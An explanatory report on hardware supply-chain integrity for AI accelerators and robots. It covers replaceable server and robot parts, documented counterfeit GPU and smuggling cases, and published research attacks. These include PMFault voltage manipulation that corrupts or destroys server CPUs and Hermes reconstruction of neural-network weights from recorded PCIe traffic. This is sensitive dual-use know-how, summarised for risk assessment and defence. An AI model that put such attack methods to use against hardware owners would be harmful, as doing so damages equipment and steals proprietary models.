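# Supply-chain integrity of hardware in AI accelerators and robots

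## Which parts can be swapped or altered, and by whom?

Hardware supply-chain integrity is the degree to which a machine's physical parts are the ones its designer specified, come from the firms named in the paperwork, and have stayed unchanged along the way. Military and aerospace buyers have worked on it for decades, largely because of fake chips. It now also matters for two newer kinds of machine, AI accelerators and robots. An AI accelerator is a processor, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that runs neural-network arithmetic quickly, and data centres install them by the thousand. A robot uses similar computers to control motors, often close to people.

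No single firm makes every part of an AI accelerator or robot. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) lists the parts of one android robot, including arm motors and gears from Keigan and Sumitomo Heavy Industries, hand motors from Maxon, waist and knee motors from Shanghai Lingkong, microphones from Roland and a small computer from Minisforum. These suppliers in turn buy chips and boards from other firms. Any of these parts may be fake or deliberately altered. How much that matters depends on what the part does and who has physical access to it.

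### The parts of an accelerator board

An accelerator board is a circuit board that carries the accelerator and its memory, power regulators and controllers. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, describes one in detail in its draft *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* (March 2023). The specification defines a module of 102 by 170 millimetres, with the accelerator on top and two connectors underneath that press into a larger baseboard. The reference system holds eight modules. NVIDIA uses its own board layout, but the kinds of parts are much the same.

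The processor, which does the arithmetic, shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory chips that hold the neural network's weights while it runs. A technician in a data centre cannot replace that memory alone, so a new processor comes with new memory. Power regulators reduce the incoming supply, 44 to 59.5 volts in the draft, to the roughly one volt that the processor needs. The module may draw up to 1,000 watts. The regulators are small soldered parts that have to be replaced at a repair bench.

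The connectors carry power, the link to the host computer, up to seven links to neighbouring modules and a slower management line. They are a natural place for an interposer, a thin board fitted between two components to read or change the signals passing between them.

The management controller is a small computer on the server board that controls power, fans and firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) independently of the main processor. Under the Open Compute Project's draft, it reads each module's temperatures, voltages and errors, and can send the module new firmware. It also reads an identity record with the module's manufacturer, part number, serial number and manufacturing date. Unless the maker locks the memory that holds this record, anyone with the right tools can give a used module a new manufacturing date.

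The parts that can be replaced in service vary by server. In its guide to the DGX B300, an eight-GPU machine, NVIDIA lets customers replace power supplies, fans, memory modules, drives, a networking bay and the control module, but tells them to use only replacements it supplies. Makers tend to reserve work on the GPU side for specialists. Lenovo's *The H100/H200 GPU Model components* allows only trained technicians to replace a GPU together with its heat sink, the baseboard under the GPUs, the switch board that connects them to the host, and the HMC card, a separate management controller for the GPUs. Dell's instructions have the repairer unscrew a single failed H100 from its tray. For newer racks, Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* has technicians replace a whole compute tray.

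NVIDIA's list of parts that customers may replace includes, surprisingly, the control module. Server makers used to build the management controller into the motherboard, but newer designs move management and security functions onto a separate card, as Cloudflare (2023), an internet-infrastructure company, explained when it announced its own design. The card that the manufacturer Flex sells carries the management controller, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a chip that stores keys and a record of the software that started) and a root of trust, the small piece of hardware whose keys and code every later security check relies on. For the older DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA lists the TPM itself as customer-replaceable. Customers can therefore swap some of the hardware that the other checks rely on.

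NVIDIA handles control card replacement mainly by supplying the new card and taking back the failed one. Under its *DC-SCM Module Replacement*, the customer gets the new card from NVIDIA's support desk, installs it, updates the system's firmware, and returns the failed card.

### The parts of a robot

A robot's computer gets all its information about the outside world from cameras, microphones, force sensors and inertial sensors (which measure rotation and acceleration). *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern sensor into four components. A transducer turns light, pressure or motion into a weak electrical signal, an amplifier strengthens the signal, a filter removes noise, and a converter turns the result into numbers, which are all the computer receives.

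Each joint holds a motor, a drive (the electronics that feed current to the motor), an encoder that measures the joint's angle, and usually a gearbox. Suppliers often sell these together as one actuator, so it is convenient to replace the whole joint in a repair. In *Handroid* (2026), a design for a machine that works both as a dexterous hand and as a humanoid, one controller commands every actuator over a shared line and reads position, speed, load and temperature back from them. If an actuator sends a wrong position, the controller needs another sensor to detect the error.

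In *Arcadian* (2026), an open-source humanoid, two battery packs from the drone maker DJI power the whole robot. They feed a power distribution board, and a wireless relay on that path lets an operator cut power to all the motors. The onboard computer is an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a small AI accelerator. It connects to the joints through two adapters, one for the arms and one for the legs and waist, so every command to the legs passes through one small adapter.

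A robot's internal data bus is the shared wiring that carries commands between its parts, often a controller area network (CAN). *Surena-V* (2025) describes a humanoid in which each lower-body motor drive has its own CAN connection, while the seven arm joints share one. Standard CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a compromised part can imitate others on the same bus, but not parts on separate connections.

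Batteries wear out, sensors need calibration and joints take mechanical stress, so repairers are most likely to change those parts. They are not especially hard to reach. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the Unitree G1 has a sealed shell, but a chest plate gives access to the central board that handles computing and power. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a teardown of the MiR-100, a wheeled industrial robot, took about four hours and twenty minutes and was enough to map how each sensor and actuator connects to the robot's internal networks.

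### Who handles a part, from design to resale

A microcontroller is a small chip with its own processor and memory, used in places such as a robot joint's drive or a server's control card. Engineers at a chip company design it and include circuit blocks licensed from other firms. A dishonest insider at this stage needs only access to the design files to alter the chip. An independent reference design could expose the change, but Wang and colleagues point out that no such reference exists when the same party controls both the change and the files used for comparison.

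A foundry then fabricates the chip from a set of masks that define its layers. The foundry's staff, and anyone else who can alter the masks or process settings, could tamper with the chip at this stage. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, malicious functionality requires fewer than ten transistors, in chips that hold billions. An attacker at the foundry has a disadvantage, though, because the designer still has a trusted file and can compare the finished chip against it.

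A packaging firm cuts up the wafer, seals each chip, prints the part number on it and tests it. Either this firm or the board maker loads the first firmware. Wang and colleagues note that cost often limits factory tests of sensors to basic functions.

During board assembly, the contract manufacturer's purchasing department may buy chips from their maker, from an authorised distributor or, in a shortage, from an independent broker. An assembler can fit a different chip, add a small one or change a copper trace. Freight companies and warehouses then handle the hardware during shipping. At installation, integrators open the chassis and set the configuration. Repair technicians probably have the widest access of anyone after the factory, because their job is to replace parts and reload firmware, and the machine has already passed its factory inspections.

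A reseller or recycler then takes over the hardware. Chips from scrapped boards go back on the market, and some return to board assembly as new stock.

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that no single company has full visibility of this path. They add that provenance, the documented history of who made, handled and changed a part, can be harder to establish in depots and field repair than in first production. This is a problem for both robots and accelerators, because their owners will keep replacing parts for years after purchase.

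*Supply Chain Risks* sorts supply-chain attack patterns from MITRE's public catalogue by phase. The design phase includes altered hardware specifications. Development and production include chips with malicious functions, code that an attacker implants during chip programming, and a subtler pattern in which someone substitutes a component in a product's baseline version, so that engineers calibrate the product around the altered part. Distribution includes the replacement of hardware in transit and "rogue integration procedures", in which an attacker changes an integration facility's routines so that it installs the attacker's parts. Sustainment, the years of use and upkeep, includes false software updates.

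MITRE's entry *Malicious Hardware Component Replacement* comes closest to describing an attack on an accelerator. In its example, an attacker swaps in a "math processor card" during shipment. The card works like the original but also lets the attacker communicate with the system from outside. The attacker needs physical access between factory and delivery, advanced knowledge of the system's design and the ability to manufacture a working substitute. MITRE rates the likelihood low and the typical severity high. The likelihood rating last changed in 2015, before today's accelerators existed, so it is weak evidence about the present risk to them.

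MITRE's *Counterfeit Hardware Component Inserted During Product Assembly* has the same two ratings. The page also presents a disputed 2018 Bloomberg report about spy chips on server motherboards as fact, although the companies involved denied it.

### Counterfeit, altered or badly programmed

A counterfeit part is a part whose origin, type, age or quality the seller misrepresents, usually for money. A typical example is a real chip from a scrapped board that someone has sanded down and re-marked as new or as a higher grade. The counterfeiter wants the chip to work well enough to avoid a complaint and has no interest in the buyer's data. The signs are mostly physical or statistical: fresh lettering over old, worn leads, electrical measurements outside the range of genuine stock, and early failures. Thummala and colleagues caution that genuine parts that have aged can give similar measurements,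 so an odd reading is a reason to inspect a part further but doesn't prove it is counterfeit.

Someone who alters a genuine part to do harm has different aims, which Wang and colleagues list as sabotage, espionage and economic gain. A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit that does harm when activated. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as an ultrasonic tone that a sensor would never encounter in normal use. The payload is what the Trojan then does, such as fixing the sensor's output at a false value. Until it is triggered, the part may behave normally, so the likelier clue is a physical difference, such as an extra component on the board or a slight change in power draw.

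A part can also carry bad firmware even when its hardware is exactly as the maker shipped it. Thummala and colleagues think firmware changes are most plausible during programming, repair, refurbishment and depot work, because legitimate reprogramming at those stages can hide them. The motive is usually the same as for a Trojan, but a careless repairer can also unintentionally expose the owner by loading an old version with known vulnerabilities. An X-ray of the chip will not reveal bad firmware, but comparing the code on the device with the code the maker released will.

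The root of trust is meant to catch that mismatch. The Open Compute Project's draft requires one in every accelerator module, consisting of a key in memory that nobody can rewrite and fixed start-up code that checks the firmware's signature on every boot. The module must also block a return to older firmware versions. The draft only recommends attestation, in which the device gives another machine a signed statement of its identity and firmware to check. An attacker who has stolen the maker's signing key can pass the signature check, and MITRE lists that attack as well.

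These cases overlap in practice. MITRE's main example of a "counterfeit" is a network card that an attacker builds to let certain traffic past a firewall, which makes it both a fake and a Trojan. Ordinary fakes matter to security even when nobody intends harm, because if re-marked chips get through a buyer's checks, a carefully altered chip probably would too.

### What a buyer can test

A buyer can test whether a part works, but can't test for everything it might do. NVIDIA recommends a stress test of about 20 minutes on the GPUs, main processor, memory and storage after a DGX server is serviced. This is a reasonable way to find a loose connector or a failing chip, but it will not detect a Trojan that leaves normal operation alone, or altered firmware that does the same work as the original.

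A longer test would not help much against a well-chosen trigger. Wang and colleagues give a random 1,024-bit input as an example of an ideal trigger. There are 2^1024 such inputs, or about 10^308, so a tester who tried a billion every second for a century would have roughly one chance in 10^290 of hitting the right one. Real Trojans may need triggers that are easier to hit. The sensor Trojans that Wang and colleagues built respond to physical signals, which are noisy, and an overly exact trigger would fail for the attacker too.

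Inspectors therefore look for indirect evidence. They can compare a part with a golden reference, a part or design file that they have good reason to trust. For example, they might compare X-ray images of a newly arrived board and a trusted one. They can also measure a side channel, a physical trace of a device's activity such as its power draw or radio emission. Thummala and colleagues recorded the power draw of a microcontroller as it ran a standard task, then trained a model on traces from good devices only, so that it would flag a device whose power use differed. Both methods need a trusted reference, but buyers of closed commercial parts do not have the design files, and representative samples can be difficult or expensive to get.

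Laboratories have stronger methods, such as taking a chip apart layer by layer. Thummala and colleagues estimate that these take days to weeks per device, and some destroy the device, so laboratories use them on small samples. If one part in a thousand is bad and a laboratory opens fifty, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the sample includes a bad part.

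## What counterfeit and tampered parts have been found?

Most known cases of fake or tampered hardware came to light because a device failed, prosecutors brought charges or someone leaked documents. The evidence is strongest where someone examined the hardware, or where the people responsible described or admitted what they did. Other cases rest on allegations not yet tested in court. A few rest on claims that the accused firms deny and that nobody has supported with a physical part.

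### Fake graphics cards

The clearest documented cases are counterfeits of the RTX 4090, a graphics card that NVIDIA released for gamers in 2022. Individuals and small laboratories also use it to train and run neural networks, though it isn't a data-centre product. A genuine card costs at least $1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU*, so marking an older chip as a 4090 is profitable.

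Early in 2026 Northwest Repair, a US repair shop, received an Asus RTX 4090 that computers did not detect. The technician found a short circuit on the memory's power supply and, under a microscope, a tiny pad from which someone seemed to have removed the solder. He then found that a forger had ground down the memory chips and laser-engraved them with the markings of GDDR6X, the fast memory that the 4090 uses. The forger had also polished and re-engraved the GPU. According to Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM*, the GPU resembled the chip from an RTX 3080 or 3090, and the position of certain dots and the layout of nearby capacitors were among the few signs of the forgery.

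Reporters disagree about what the chips contained. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes the card as completely empty, but according to heise's *Almost perfect forgery*, Tony did not investigate what was under the plastic of the memory chips. Tony, an experienced repairer, thinks only a factory could do work of this quality, but he is guessing from the workmanship, and nobody has traced the card to a factory. The seller said the card came from a pallet of Amazon goods.

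In June 2026 Brother Zhang, a well-known hardware dealer in China, bought a second-hand RTX 4090 for 1,500 yuan, about $221. The markings on its GPU named the right chip but used the wrong typeface, and the date code implied a 2030 manufacturing date. TechSpot reported that the die, normally the piece of silicon that does the computing, was plastic. Someone had glued it and fake memory chips onto the board to fill the empty spaces. Zhang confirmed this by comparing the card with photographs of a genuine board, a simple kind of golden reference. Some capacitors were in the wrong place, and the die lacked a QR code.

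A Russian repairer known as VIK-off found a more careful fake in October 2026. A customer had paid 30,000 roubles, about $350, for a bare RTX 4090 board as a repair project. The board had no cooler, so it was difficult to test before buying. According to Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project*, the forger had copied the chip markings and even the compound around the processor, and soldered the dummy GPU down through a grid of solder balls, as a factory would. The colour of its base, its reflections and some of the lettering were slightly off. When VIK-off removed it, the contacts underneath did not look like those of a working processor. One memory chip appeared to be GDDR6, a slower type, with markings that closely resembled those of the memory maker Micron.

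None of these three cards worked, so a buyer could have caught the fake by testing the card before paying. Other fakes contain a real GPU, but an older or weaker one. TechSpot also reported that in 2025 a technician in China found RTX 3090 or 3080 dies in three of the four RTX 4090s he had received for repair. That is a sample of only four cards, all of which already had faults. Zhang has also taken apart a fake RTX 4080 that held a laptop version of the RTX 3060 and fake memory. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM shortage fuels fake GPU scams* links this scam to the shortage of memory chips and the resulting high prices.

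Demand from AI also contributes to this market more directly. For years, workshops have moved GPUs from defective gaming cards onto new boards for AI data centres, and heise notes that US export restrictions on fast GPUs have created a grey market. Moving the GPUs leaves empty boards behind, and some of the scammers presumably use those.

### Fake data-centre accelerators

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a counterfeit data-centre accelerator, such as a fake NVIDIA H100. The closest case is an unresolved question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GPU authenticity*, from a buyer of second-hand H100 cards. The buyer wrote that the cards had the wrong device ID, the number that identifies a card's model to the host computer. The cards were made for a standard PCIe slot, but the ID was for the SXM5 version, a module that mounts on a baseboard. One of the screws was also covered by a "warranty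 void if removed" sticker, which the buyer had not seen on factory-sealed cards. The cards otherwise looked fine.

Someone replied that the buyer could verify the chip's identity cryptographically, but that the check would also pass if someone had desoldered a genuine chip from an SXM5 module and got it working on a PCIe card. Such a transfer would explain the wrong ID, but nobody in the thread confirmed that it had happened. If it had, the cards would be counterfeit in the sense that the seller had misrepresented their origin, even though NVIDIA had made the chips.

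Substitute parts can also enter hardware during repair. The United States barred sales of A100 and H100 GPUs to China in September 2022, but Notebookcheck reports that Chinese workshops repair both. Many of these GPUs have run at full load for years, so their power circuits, memory packages and fans need servicing. One graphics-card specialist set up a subsidiary for this work in late 2024. Owners of banned hardware presumably can't rely on NVIDIA for spare parts, so the workshops have to find them elsewhere. There is no public evidence that they have used fakes.

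Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* summarises the year's reports to ERAI, a company that collects warnings about suspect electronic parts. It suggests that high-end AI components are difficult to counterfeit because of their complexity and the regulations around them. This is plausible for the accelerator itself, because a buyer would notice if a fake H100 ran neural networks much more slowly than a real one. It is less convincing for the ordinary voltage regulators, small controllers and connectors around the accelerator, which counterfeiters can copy much more easily.

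### The Super Micro export case

The largest known batch of fake AI hardware was meant to fool inspectors rather than buyers, according to US prosecutors. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. The main public account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, in which the department stresses that these are allegations.

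Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. The servers went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to that company. A logistics firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without the licence that US law requires. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted during a few weeks in April and May 2025. Press reports often give the $2.5 billion total as the amount diverted.

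Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to check that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouses where the servers should have been. Some were on display for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attaching them to the replicas and their boxes.

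The servers that reached China in this case were genuine, and the fakes stayed in the warehouse. Prosecutors do not allege that anyone planted counterfeit parts in AI servers, although some machine-written web pages describe the case that way. The case is still good evidence that a serial-number sticker proves very little about the machine under it.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, covering export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer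 disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might produce documents useful to the defence.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. In August 2026 the company announced that an inquiry led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Gerut (2026) pointed out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the company gave few details of what the inquiry did find. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that it was also investigating, and complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro. The company disputes that complaint.

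Smugglers can also disguise real chips as products that attract less attention. In December 2025 prosecutors charged a New York resident, Fanyue Gong, with hiring workers to replace NVIDIA labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The charge against Gong was an allegation when prosecutors announced it.

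### Deliberate tampering

The best-known precedent for tampering in transit comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The journalist Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014) includes a 2010 internal NSA document leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. In it, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted routers and servers being shipped to foreign customers, installed surveillance implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on. Photographs showed staff opening a box labelled with the name of the network-equipment maker Cisco. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama.

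The people doing this work described it themselves, which is strong evidence that the practice existed. Their description does not establish how many devices the agency altered or whether any customer noticed. The practice also matches the distribution-phase attacks in MITRE's catalogue.

The most disputed claim also concerns Supermicro. In October 2018 Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley of *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported, in "The Big Hack", that Chinese military operatives had put tiny spy chips on Supermicro motherboards at subcontractors' factories in China. They cited 17 anonymous sources and wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside investigator hired by Supermicro tested a sample of its motherboards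 and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

The attack is technically possible, and laboratories have built comparable implants. But if altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, there should be many to find, and nobody has published an example in the eight years since. Intelligence agencies might keep such a find secret, and firms have commercial reasons to say nothing, but it seems less likely that every affected company and independent researcher would stay quiet for so long. The story is probably wrong in at least its main claims, though outsiders cannot prove that.

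There is even less public evidence for a Chinese accusation against NVIDIA. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, a reduced version of its chips for the Chinese market. The regulator did not publish a technical demonstration, and NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. The security writer Bruce Schneier relayed the accusation in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), where a reader asked how a shutdown command would reach a GPU that sits inside a computer and does no networking itself.

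In the deadliest documented case, pagers and then walkie-talkies belonging to members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon on 17 and 18 September 2024, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands, including bystanders. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed in November that he had approved the pager operation. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese firm, which said that a company in Budapest had made them under licence. The walkie-talkies carried the name of Icom, a Japanese maker that had stopped producing the model about ten years earlier.

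Reuters reported that the explosive was inside the pagers' batteries and that Hezbollah had passed some of the pagers through airport scanners without raising an alarm. The devices also worked as pagers. The attackers had become the supplier, so they did not need to intercept a delivery, and a buyer who checked only for tampering after the pagers left the factory would have found nothing.

In both the NSA and pager cases, a state with a large budget chose a particular target and knew what that target was buying. Such an attack is a realistic worry for a government laboratory or a leading AI company, but much less so for a warehouse with twenty robots.

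### Remote access in the Unitree Go1

The case cited most often for robots involved a hidden remote-access service rather than a swapped part. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a four-legged robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, contained an undocumented service called CloudSail, which started on its own and connected to a server when the robot was online. Anyone with the right CloudSail key could list the connected robots and reach them. Because the robots' computers had a weak default password, an attacker could then see through the cameras or take control of the robot.

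The public vulnerability database lists the service as CVE-2025-2894 and describes it as a backdoor that gives complete remote control to the manufacturer and anyone else with the key. Unitree called it a security vulnerability, said hackers had obtained the key for a third-party service, and shut the service down. It is still debatable whether Unitree intended the service as a backdoor or as a support tool that it failed to document. Leaving a remote-maintenance tool in a shipped product is a common mistake, and the weak password suggests carelessness more than well-planned espionage.

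Checks against counterfeits would not have helped because the service came from the maker. The robot had the parts Unitree specified and the software Unitree had released. An owner could find the problem only by examining the robot's network activity. There seems to be no public case of someone swapping a robot's motor, sensor or controller for an altered one to cause harm.

### How many counterfeits do companies report?

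ERAI, which publishes the most regular public counts of suspect parts, logged 768 in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The count rose to 1,055 in 2024, the highest since 2015, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, then fell by 29 per cent to 748 in 2025. Much of the rise and fall came from a batch of 248 parts, mostly or entirely counterfeit fan assemblies, that the US government reported in May 2024. Without that batch, the fall is about 7 per cent.

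These totals also include parts that are only faulty. In the 2025 data, Akhoundov classes about 69 per cent of parts as suspected counterfeits and 31 per cent as nonconforming, which means that they failed to meet their specification but showed no other signs of forgery. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025), which counts suspect items across its own sites, leaves out items that are merely defective, so the two sets of totals are not comparable.

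Independent distributors supplied 48 per cent of ERAI's 2025 reports and test laboratories 32 per cent. Original component makers supplied 4 per cent, and companies that sell finished equipment, which would include server and robot makers, supplied less than 1 per cent. A server maker that found fake power regulators could return them without reporting them. A lack of reports about AI hardware is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is free of counterfeit or tampered parts.

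Brands that first appeared in ERAI's reports in 2025 include Supermicro and Raspberry Pi, whose small computers are common in research robots. The reports cover faulty parts as well as suspected fakes, so a listing does not prove that anyone counterfeited either firm's products. Programmable logic chips, which engineers can configure after manufacture, are the most frequently reported parts, at more than 15 per cent of the total. Robot makers use them to control motors and process sensor signals.

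Of the suspected counterfeits in ERAI's 2025 data, 24 per cent passed an electrical test and 12 per cent failed one. The rest apparently came with no electrical result. So about two in three parts with a reported result passed, and Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher because firms often leave successful tests out of their reports. Avoiding discontinued parts isn't enough to protect buyers. Those made up 60 per cent of the 2025 reports, but 36 per cent concerned parts still in production.

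US agencies and contractors warn each other about bad parts through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), which the government runs. Recent public totals are hard to find. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, or about 105 a year. Contractors submitted most of them. The office also found that the Defense Department was not checking whether its own agencies reported as they should, and that the agencies had no common standard for how much evidence a report needed. A rise in the count could therefore mean more counterfeits, better testing or stricter reporting.

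Fraud is clearly common, though nobody knows how common. Repairers keep finding fake graphics cards, and a small set of reporters sends ERAI hundreds of suspect components every year. Proven sabotage is rare, and there is no confirmed case in an AI accelerator or a robot. Some of this difference exists because sabotage is harder to detect. A plastic GPU fails as soon as someone plugs it in, while a competent saboteur makes sure the altered part works. But sabotage is probably also less common, because it is expensive and needs a particular target, while a counterfeiter can make money from any buyer.

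## What can a tampered part do to an AI accelerator?

There is no confirmed sabotage to study, so the evidence on what a tampered part could do to an AI accelerator comes from researchers who have built or simulated attacks. These attacks involve the power supply, the link between the accelerator and its host computer, or the chip itself. Some were tested on hardware that anyone can buy, while others exist only as circuit simulations.

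In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories argue that someone who breaks into an AI system may care less about copying files than about changing what the system does. The attacker might slow it down, flood its users with false alarms or make it less accurate. Smith and Ingram list hardware Trojans in GPUs as a way to corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or extract information. They cite academic research for this but no incidents.

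### Power regulators and the management controller

A processor works reliably only within a narrow range of supply voltages. If the voltage falls, transistors switch more slowly, and a circuit may fail to finish a calculation before the next clock tick and cause the processor to store a wrong bit. If the voltage falls further, the processor crashes. Too much voltage can destroy the chip. Anyone who controls the power regulator can therefore cause any of these failures.

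In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) showed that software alone can corrupt and destroy an Intel Xeon processor on a widely used Supermicro server board. The CPU requests the voltage it needs from the board's regulator over a dedicated connection. Commands sent to the regulator over the Power Management Bus (PMBus), an open standard for monitoring and adjusting power supplies, can override that request. On this board the PMBus joins a general-purpose bus shared by several other chips, including the management controller, so an attacker who compromises any chip on that bus can control the CPU's voltage.

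Chen and Oswald attacked the server through its management controller, which most servers have and which can be reached in several ways. The controller's firmware had weak encryption and signing, and the controller did not authenticate firmware upgrades. It also accepted commands from the server's operating system without a password. The attacker needs administrator rights on the server but neither physical access nor a controller login, so the whole attack can run over a network.

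One PMFault experiment lowered the voltage while the CPU ran code protected by Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an Intel feature that is supposed to shield a program even from the machine's own administrator. The code produced wrong results. An earlier attack, Plundervolt, had caused the same faults, and Intel had responded by disabling the software control it used. PMFault reaches the voltage regulator by another route, so Intel's fix does not stop it. Attestation did not help either, because the management controller keeps its firmware in a separate chip that SGX cannot check.

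In the other experiment, Chen and Oswald raised the CPU's voltage. Intel specifies a maximum of 1.52 volts for this CPU, but they could set the regulator as high as 2.84 volts, and the excess voltage permanently destroyed the CPU. Software could reconfigure or switch off the regulator's overcurrent protection. Chen and Oswald suggest that ransomware with administrator rights could use this attack to destroy a server's processor.

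The researchers reported the problem to Intel and Supermicro in April 2022. Supermicro rated it high severity in its advisory *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023). Supermicro's next generation of boards checks the management controller's firmware at start-up and filters PMBus commands, either of which stops the attack. Intel found that its own server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on what the attack meant for SGX. The affected Supermicro board also has two jumpers (small removable connectors) that can disconnect the regulator from the bus, but they are connected by default and the manual does not mention them. Some other boards have no such jumpers, so the regulator is always connected to the management controller.

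The first attacks required physical access. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues presented the first hardware voltage attack on a full Intel CPU, which they carried out by attaching two wires to the connection between the CPU and its voltage regulator. Other researchers disturbed the voltage of the separate security processor inside AMD's server chips, loaded their own firmware onto it and extracted secret keys. With those keys, they could attack the machine later without keeping physical access to it. A repair technician who has a server for an afternoon might therefore be able to compromise it for years.

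The PMFault experiments exploited bad security in a genuine management controller. But a tampered control card would put an attacker in the same position even without a software flaw to exploit, and a software update might not remove it. This is a good reason to worry about the control module that customers can replace in newer NVIDIA servers. A tampered regulator would be simpler still, since it already sets the voltage and would not need commands.

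Chen and Oswald tested server CPUs, and it is less clear how the attack would work on accelerators. The Open Compute Project's draft lets the management controller read an accelerator module's voltages, but whether the controller can also set them depends on each board's design, which makers seldom publish. The physics is the same, though, and the regulators on a module that draws so much power could do a lot of damage.

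A tampered part seems most likely to be used for sabotage. Neural networks tolerate occasional wrong bits fairly well, so an attacker would need much finer timing to change a model's answers in a controlled way than to destroy the hardware. Sabotage through software would also scale better than physical tampering. A data centre with thousands of identical boards could lose many processors at once to a single flaw, whereas someone who tampers with parts in transit has to alter each one, unless they control the supplier.

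### The link between host and accelerator

Most accelerators connect to their host computer through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard high-speed connection for graphics cards and storage drives. When a program runs a neural network on a GPU, the host sends the network's weights over this link, along with the kernels (small programs that calculate each layer) and the commands that launch them. Unless the operator turns on encryption, anyone who can record the traffic can read all of it.

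*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) shows how to reconstruct entire neural networks from such recordings. The paper considers a company that sells a device containing its private model, such as a surveillance system or a self-driving car's computer. A customer may want to copy the model to avoid paying the yearly licence fee. Even if the host and the GPU are each well protected, the customer can open the case and place a recording instrument between them.

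The recording alone was not enough, for three reasons. NVIDIA does not publish its driver code or the format of the commands its GPUs receive. The traffic omits some essential information, such as whether a layer is a convolution or a simple weighted sum, because the host works that out before sending anything. And running the network on one image produces millions of packets, often out of order, of which only 1 to 2 per cent are useful.

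Zhu and colleagues therefore did much of the work in advance by running models they already knew on the same kind of GPU. They learned to recognise the commands and noticed that each type of layer has its own kernel. From this they built a database that links kernels to layer types and records where each kernel's settings appear in the traffic. They then recorded the traffic while the victim's model processed a single image. They put the packets back in order using their identification numbers, discarded the irrelevant ones and looked up the rest in the database. This gave them the order and type of the layers, each layer's settings and all the weights.

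Tests of the attack used three consumer NVIDIA cards (the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti) and three image-recognition networks. Each reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. Earlier theft methods mostly recovered a network's general structure or trained a less accurate imitation.

This attack would be harder against a large model in a data centre. The weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than those of the test networks, and operators usually spread them across many accelerators, so an attacker would need to record several links as the model loads. The attacker would also have to rebuild the database for each new GPU design. A hidden interposer, unlike the researchers' laboratory instrument, would need to store the captured data or send it out without anyone noticing.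 The attack would still be possible, but it would probably take a well-funded attacker with help from someone inside the data centre. The original attack is much more realistic against a robot or a car, because its owner can open it at leisure.

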